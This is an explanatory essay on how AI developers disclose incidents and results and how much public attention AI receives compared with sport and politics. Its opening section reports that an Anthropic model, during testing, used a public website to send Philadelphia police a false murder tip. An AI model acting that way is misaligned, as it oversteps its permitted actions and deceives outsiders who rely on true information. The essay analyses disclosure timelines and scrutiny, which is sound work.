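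Anthropic had good reason to publish the facts quickly in July, but the urgency didn't justify adding a reassuring interpretation. Its account of the dates, models and damage mostly held up. In a first notice, the company could have listed those facts and said that it didn't yet know why the models had behaved as they did.

The count of incidents also changed. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test runs in July but missed a set of transcripts that it found in August, while preparing material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. Because it had published the size of the first search, readers could see how much larger the second one was. Anthropic also agreed to let METR investigate independently for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff.

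The correction itself was good. It repeated the original claim and explained what was wrong with it and why the mistake happened, so readers of the July post could tell exactly which part to stop believing.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic faced stronger criticism in October. On 18 July, one of its models had used a public website to send the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case", according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reported that a spam filter caught the tip before it reached detectives.

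Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, and published a report two days later. The police complained that they had gone months without being told (Landymore, *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, 2026). Mitchell writes that the company took more than two months to find out about the tip (*Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026). If so, it knew for at most 19 days before telling the police, though a reader of the complaint could easily think it had knowingly kept quiet for months.

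| Case | From the event to its discovery | From discovery to telling those affected | From telling them to telling the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three incidents disclosed in July | Up to nearly four months | Three days for those Anthropic could reach | Three days |
| Philadelphia tip | More than two months | At most 19 days | Two days |

Most of the delay in both cases came before anyone at Anthropic knew what had happened. The police still had good reason to complain, because a false tip can waste detectives' time whether or not the company knows about it. But a rule requiring companies to report an incident within a few days of discovering it would have made little difference, and it could give them a reason not to look for incidents. Announcements of such incidents should therefore give the dates of both the event and its discovery, so that outsiders can judge the company's monitoring.

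### A sequence for announcing a result

For an ordinary result, the following order would have prevented most of these problems:

1. **Write the claim in one sentence.** It should include the most important limit, such as "found published solutions to ten problems". Staff should use the same sentence in their own posts.
2. **Ask an outsider to check it.** For a benchmark, the outsider should repeat the test. For a proof, Lean can check the steps, but a specialist should check the statement, the credit to earlier work and any claim that the result is new.
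3. **Agree a date with the people affected.** A contest's organisers may want time for the students, for example. If several companies have results, the organisers should also ask those that didn't enter.
4. **Publish the evidence with the announcement.** This means the full report, the number of attempts, the cost and the name of whoever checked the result. If part of the work is unchecked, the announcement should say which part.
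5. **Keep a dated record of changes.** Readers should be able to see what the original said, what replaced it and why.
6. **Correct mistakes where people saw them.** A false post needs a visible correction attached to it, and reporters who repeated the claim need a message. Quietly editing a web page reaches almost nobody who read the first version.

If a test has harmed someone, the developer should stop the test and tell the victims before doing anything else. Victims need to know which systems or records the model reached, when, and whom to contact, even if the cause is still unclear. The public notice can follow within days and leave out any method that others could copy. The outside investigation then comes after the announcement, so the notice should name the investigators and say when they expect to report.

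## How much attention the public pays to AI compared with sport, politics and other subjects

OpenAI's post about its October 2026 mathematics results had 15.2 million views within a day, but a view of a social media post only means that it appeared on a screen. Judging how much attention AI gets requires comparing it with other subjects on the same measure. Each measure counts something slightly different, and AI's rank changes a good deal from one to the next.

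### Google searches

Every December, Google publishes lists of the year's trending searches. Search Engine Land gives the global and American lists for 2025. *Google’s Year in Search 2026 highlights World Cup fever, GTA VI* (Steele, 2026) gives what appears to be the American list for 2026.

| Rank | 2025, global | 2025, United States | 2026, apparently United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini | Charlie Kirk | FIFA World Cup |
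| 2 | India vs England | KPop Demon Hunters | Dolly Parton |
| 3 | Charlie Kirk | Labubu | Knicks vs Spurs |
| 4 | Club World Cup | iPhone 17 | Election results |
| 5 | India vs Australia | One Big Beautiful Bill Act | Hayden Panettiere |
| 6 | DeepSeek | Zohran Mamdani | Nancy Guthrie |
| 7 | Asia Cup | DeepSeek | Hantavirus |
| 8 | Iran | Government shutdown | Iran |
| 9 | iPhone 17 | FIFA Club World Cup | Silver price today |
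| 10 | Pakistan and India | Tariffs | Chuck Norris |

Gemini, Google's AI assistant, led Google's global list of trending searches in 2025, and at least four of the other nine entries were about sport. In 2026 no AI product made the top ten. Google's list of trending news for 2026 included a winter storm and the price of oil but no AI story. The entry closest to AI was Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, who came tenth on the list of people.

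These lists rank searches by growth rather than volume, so they don't show that Americans lost interest in AI. According to Search Engine Journal, the 2025 queries were the ones that grew fastest relative to 2024. Suppose searches for Gemini rise from 10 million to 100 million in a year, while searches for the weather stay at 2 billion. Only Gemini would make the list. If Gemini then stayed at 100 million, it would drop off the next year's list even though people searched for it just as often.

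The method also favours events that don't happen every year. The World Cup came first in Japan too, according to ケータイ Watch's *グーグル、2026年の急上昇検索ランキングを発表* (2026). Google compared searches from 1 January to 20 November with the year before, and there was no men's World Cup in 2025, so a large rise was almost certain.

A search for a product is also poor evidence of interest in its test results. Most people who search for "Gemini" probably want to use it, much as people search for their bank by name. Searches for DeepSeek are better evidence. They surged after news that a cheap Chinese model rivalled the leading American ones, so some of the people searching were presumably curious about what it could do.

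Google Trends, a public tool for comparing searches, has a different weakness. It sets the busiest point in a comparison to 100 and scales everything else accordingly. Suppose an AI product gets 10 million searches every week, and a tournament gets 100 million a week for four weeks and 1 million a week for the rest of the year. The chart would show the tournament peaking at 100 and the product staying at 10, even though the product had more searches over the year (520 million, compared with 448 million). Anyone who publishes such a chart should give the average over the whole period beside the peak.

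### Wikipedia page views

Wikipedia publishes actual counts of page views, which makes it the best free source for comparing subjects. The article on ChatGPT was the most viewed in English in 2023, with 49.5 million views, according to Fortune (2023). The Cricket World Cup had 38.2 million and the Indian Premier League, a cricket competition, had 32.0 million.

The order was very different in 2024, which had a US presidential election, an Indian general election and a summer Olympics.

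| English Wikipedia article | Views in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Kamala Harris | 29.0 million |
| 2024 United States presidential election | 27.9 million |
| Indian Premier League | 24.6 million |
| 2024 Indian general election | 18.1 million |
| Taylor Swift | 17.1 million |
| ChatGPT | 16.6 million |
| 2024 Summer Olympics | 16.1 million |
| UEFA Euro 2024 (football) | 15.7 million |

Views of ChatGPT fell by two-thirds in a year, but it still had slightly more than the Olympics. The election had about 1.7 times as many views as ChatGPT.

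In monthly rankings, no article about AI came first on English Wikipedia between July 2015 and October 2025, even in 2023. In *Wikipedia at 25* (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026), the Pew Research Center, an American organisation that studies public opinion, listed the most-viewed article for each of these 124 months. Of these articles, 46% are about prominent people, 31% are about films or television, and 14% are about events such as the World Cup.

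The two results are consistent because ChatGPT's views were spread over the year, at an average of a little over 4 million a month. The least-viewed monthly winner of 2023, the Indian film *Pathaan*, had 6.8 million. Views for sport are concentrated in shorter periods, and about 30 million of the Cricket World Cup's views came in October and November. An annual ranking therefore makes AI look more popular relative to sport than a monthly ranking does.

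News can produce far larger bursts of attention. Mouriquand (2025) reports that the article on the activist Charlie Kirk had nearly 45 million views in 2025. Almost 15 million of those came on the day in September when a gunman killed him, which is close to the ChatGPT article's total for all of 2024. Igordebraga, CAWylie and colleagues (2026) record in *The grass was greener, the light was brighter* that the 2026 World Cup article had 4.6 million views in one week of June, during the tournament. The ChatGPT article averaged about 1 million views a week in 2023, its best year.

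Some people who opened Wikipedia's ChatGPT article may have been trying to reach the chatbot. Wikipedia leaves YouTube and Facebook out of its official rankings because most people who open those articles were probably looking for the websites. *The most viewed articles of 2025* (Igordebraga, AndrewPeterT and colleagues, 2026) includes ChatGPT, but future rankings will exclude it. If the reason is the same, the article's 49.5 million views in 2023 overstate curiosity about AI by an unknown amount.

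AI is also changing how well Wikipedia page views measure public attention. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in October 2025 that human page views had fallen by about 8% in a year, and blamed chatbots and AI search summaries. People interested in AI are probably the most likely to ask a chatbot instead, so the fall may be steeper for articles about AI than for those about football.

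Views of a single article are a crude measure of interest in a subject. Pössel (2026), in *English-speaking Wikipedia users' interest in astronomy*, compared sciences by the 30 most-viewed terms in each. Astronomy drew significantly more interest than biology, chemistry or geology, but not more than physics, largely because the two lists shared many terms. The same method would suit AI, whose readers are spread over articles on many products and companies. Researchers would first have to decide whether to include Elon Musk as an AI term, and that choice could determine the result.

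### A month of web browsing

Browsing records can show what share of a person's reading concerns AI, which page views can't. For *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2025), Pew bought the March 2025 browsing records of 900 American adults who had agreed to let an app track them. The researchers searched the text of the pages for AI terms and trained a model to separate passing mentions from pages focused on AI.

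| What people visited during the month | Share of the 900 |
|---|---|
| Any page that mentioned AI | 93% |
| A news page that mentioned AI | 52% |
| A page focused on AI, including AI tools | 49% |
| The website of an AI tool | 13% |
| Results of a search about AI | 10% |
| A news article that discussed AI in depth | 8% |

The group made about 2.46 million visits, and 7% were to pages that mentioned AI. Many of those mentions were trivial, such as Facebook's link to its assistant or a label on an Amazon product. Pages focused on AI made up less than 0.05% of visits, or fewer than about 1,230. People who saw any of these pages typically saw three.

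Even the 8% who read an in-depth news article weren't necessarily reading about what AI can do. Chapekis and colleagues' examples include a stock market story that discussed Nvidia's chips and one about Hollywood celebrities and copyright. The share who read about a test result must have been smaller.

The study's main limitation here is that Pew didn't count visits to pages about sport or politics, so there are no equivalent figures to compare with the 0.05%. The study is also from early 2025, and it missed phone apps, untracked work computers and anything behind a login, where people now do much of their reading and watching. It does show that people can see the word "AI" dozens of times a month and learn almost nothing about the technology.

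### What people tell surveys

Surveys suggest greater public attention to AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reproduces Pew figures showing that 47% of American adults had heard "a lot" about AI in 2025, up from 26% in 2022. The share was 62% among people aged 18 to 29 and 32% among those 65 and over.

The figures are consistent with the browsing study because someone can hear a lot about AI from advertisements and worried relatives without ever choosing to read about it. They also show how far the Wikipedia counts can mislead. Because people look up something new once and then just use it, views of the ChatGPT article collapsed between 2023 and 2024, even though ChatGPT kept growing and had 900 million weekly users by February 2026.

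Pew's March 2026 survey of 1,031 adults, reported in *Americans say keeping up with key news topics is crucial* (Wang, 2026), doesn't allow a direct comparison of AI with politics because AI wasn't one of its 11 news topics. The closest topic was federal regulation of technology and media companies.

| Topic | Feel highly informed | Think it highly important to stay informed |
|---|---|---|
| Voting and election processes | 50% | 82% |
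| Immigration and citizenship policies | 39% | 76% |
| The healthcare system | 34% | 82% |
| Economic and tax policies | 24% | 75% |
| Marijuana regulation | 23% | 31% |
| Regulation of technology and media companies | 15% | 52% |

People felt less informed about technology regulation than about any of the other 10 topics. It also had the largest share of people (17%) who said they got no information on the topic. Regulation is only a small part of AI as a subject, and AI is only part of technology regulation, so these numbers are only weak evidence of how much attention people pay to AI. Someone could follow new AI models closely without knowing what Congress is doing about them.

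*AI Fatigue*, in Hungarian Conservative, describes a 2025 Youth Research Institute survey in which 76% of Americans aged 15 to 39 thought people talked about AI much more than they did five years earlier. Migration came second in that group, at 67%. Among Hungarians of the same ages, the figure for AI was 88%.

Like Google's list, the question is flawed because it asks about growth. ChatGPT didn't exist five years earlier, so AI started from a very low base, while migration had been a major political subject throughout. The question also asks what other people talk about. Only 37% of the young Americans and 21% of the young Hungarians wanted more discussion of AI. *AI Fatigue* takes this as a sign that people are tiring of the subject, but someone who thinks the current amount is about right wouldn't want more either.

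### Matches between people and machines

AI has occasionally been a spectator event. The Loebner Prize attracted reporters but not crowds, while two board game matches reached the general public. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, over six games. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players, four games to one.

| Event | Reported audience | What the figure counts |
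|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue v Kasparov, 1997 | 74 million hits from about 4 million users | Requests to IBM's website, counted by IBM |
| Super Bowl, 1997 | 88 million | Average US television audience |
| AlphaGo v Lee Sedol, 2016 | More than 200 million | DeepMind's worldwide figure for the match |
| World Cup final, 2018 | 517 million, or more than 1.1 billion | FIFA's average live audience, or everyone who tuned in at some point |
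| Harris–Trump debate, 2024 | 67 million | US television audience |

The figures for the two AI matches are uncertain. A web server records a hit for every file it sends, so one visitor opening a page full of pictures could generate a dozen. IBM's numbers work out to about 18 hits per user. The 74 million hits therefore don't show how many people visited, and even the 4 million users may include people counted twice because they visited from both home and work.

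AlphaGo's reported audience of 200 million is harder to dismiss, because Go is very popular in East Asia. Press reports put the Chinese audience for the first game at 60 million. But DeepMind had an obvious interest in reporting a large number, and a total for five games over a week isn't comparable with the average audience for one evening. The definition of an audience also matters a lot, since one of FIFA's two figures for the same football match is more than twice the other. AlphaGo's audience was plausibly larger than a Super Bowl's and well short of a World Cup final's.

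Audiences for newer exhibitions are even harder to measure. In August 2025 Kaggle, Google's site for data-science contests, staged a chess knockout between eight language models, which OpenAI's o3 won. Several chess channels covered it, so adding up their video views would count many fans more than once.

The knockout also shows that a contest can be entertaining but provide weak evidence of which model is best. It would have produced a champion even if all eight models had been equally good. Kaggle ranked the models using a much larger set of games, which hardly anyone would want to watch, in which each model played all the others.

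### Whether attention improves scrutiny

Sports fans can argue about a result in detail because they know the rules, trust that the officials don't work for either team, and have the score of every match. AI testing only partly meets these conditions.

| Feature | Major sport | AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | The same for both sides, and set before play | Benchmarks usually fix the questions and scoring, but developers often choose the tools, computing power and number of attempts |
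| Neutral officials | A league or federation appoints them | Outside evaluators test some models, often with access that the developer can withdraw |
| Complete results | Every defeat goes on the record | Developers can leave out attempts, versions of a model and whole tests |
| Someone motivated to object | The losing side, which saw everything | Competitors and critics, who often can't see the evidence |

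The most serious gap is the lack of complete results. A football club can't play 27 matches in private and publish only the best one, but Meta could do roughly that on a leaderboard before it released Llama 4.

A developer that announces a test in advance and runs it in public can't choose which of that test's results to report. AlphaGo lost the fourth game of its live match in front of the whole audience, so DeepMind had no way to withhold the result, and anyone can still replay every move. The match showed that AlphaGo could beat a champion at Go, but it didn't test any other skill.

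Watching a public match can leave some questions unanswered. After losing the second game in 1997, Kasparov suspected that a human had helped Deep Blue and asked for the machine's logs, which IBM published only later. Millions more spectators would not have helped, because the evidence was inside the computer.

The same has happened in sport. The cyclist Lance Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times in front of huge crowds. He lost the titles in 2012, after the US Anti-Doping Agency had collected sworn statements from his former teammates. The agency's powers and witnesses mattered far more than the size of the crowds.

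Attention does help in one way, by making it likelier that someone qualified sees a claim. Suppose one reader in 100,000 has the knowledge and the patience to check it. The chance that at least one of N readers does so is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ᴺ

This gives about 10% for 10,000 readers, 63% for 100,000 and more than 99.9% for a million. For example, Kevin Weil's 2025 post about ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems reached Thomas Bloom, who ran the list of problems and knew at once what was wrong with it.

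The same formula shows when more attention stops being useful. Once a million people have seen a claim, another ten million add almost nothing. If the developer has withheld the evidence, no reader can check the claim, however many there are. Readers aren't independent of each other, and one mathematician with a blog can be worth thousands of casual readers, but neither fact changes the conclusion. The parliamentary request for METR's unredacted study of Anthropic came from one committee chair who had read about it. He was interested enough to ask but still couldn't see the evidence.

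### Whether the public judges AI progress well

The public hears a lot about AI, but the evidence is mixed on whether this attention has given people a fair idea of how fast it is improving. The results depend on whether the question is about the present or the future.

Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) compared August polls of the company's staff and of American adults. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do. But 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public.

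The agreement about the present is encouraging, since Anthropic's staff are unlikely to be badly wrong about what current models can do. The gap between the forecasts for 2030 is harder to interpret, partly because nobody can check either one yet. People who expect little from AI also rarely go to work at Anthropic, and those who work there have a financial interest in the company's success.

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. The public and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting other events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

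Todd's own forecast was also too low. He expected AI to reach 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but by Todd's count it was $100 billion in July.

The superforecasters did about as badly as everyone else, and inattention can't explain it, because they study a question carefully before they answer it. They may have assumed that AI would advance at the usual pace of technological change, an assumption that works for most subjects but failed here.

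A Forecasting Research Institute survey, summarised by Stanford HAI, compared 68 forecasts by experts and the public. On questions about AI's capabilities, the public agreed with the experts only 9% of the time. When they differed, the public expected slower progress in 71% of cases. For 2030, experts forecast a FrontierMath score 25 points higher than the public did.

The one exception was that the public thought it more likely than the experts did that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million reward. AI proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. One success can't show that the public's probabilities were generally better, and people who had never heard of the prize may have just assumed that computers are good at mathematics. But it is a reason not to treat every difference from expert opinion as ignorance.

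### Correlation and cause

This evidence doesn't show how hearing about AI affects people's judgement. The share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI rose by 21 points in three years, and the public's forecasts were still poor. But AI was improving unusually fast, and the forecasts might have been even worse if people had heard less.

Comparing individuals doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a survey finds that people who hear a lot about AI know more about it. The reason could be that people who use AI at work both hear more and know more. Take 1,000 people, half of them users, and assume that hearing about AI teaches nobody anything:

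| Group | Hear a lot | Hear little | Know what current models can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 users | 400 | 100 | 60%, however much they hear |
| 500 non-users | 100 | 400 | 30%, however much they hear |

Among the 500 people who hear a lot about AI, 54% know the answer (240 users and 30 non-users). Among the 500 who hear little, 36% do (60 users and 120 non-users). The survey would show an 18-point gap even though hearing about AI had no effect.

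Causation could also run the other way. People who understand AI may seek out more news about it, and serious scrutiny may attract attention. Many people, for example, first heard of METR because it had published something worth arguing about.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could recruit 2,000 people and choose half at random to receive a short monthly account of new AI test results, with earlier scores and dates. The other half would get sports news of the same length. After six months, everyone would say what current models can do and forecast a few results due by a fixed date. With groups this size, the researchers would usually detect a difference of about six percentage points. They could also send a third group only the headlines, to test whether people learn from the details or just from hearing about AI more often.
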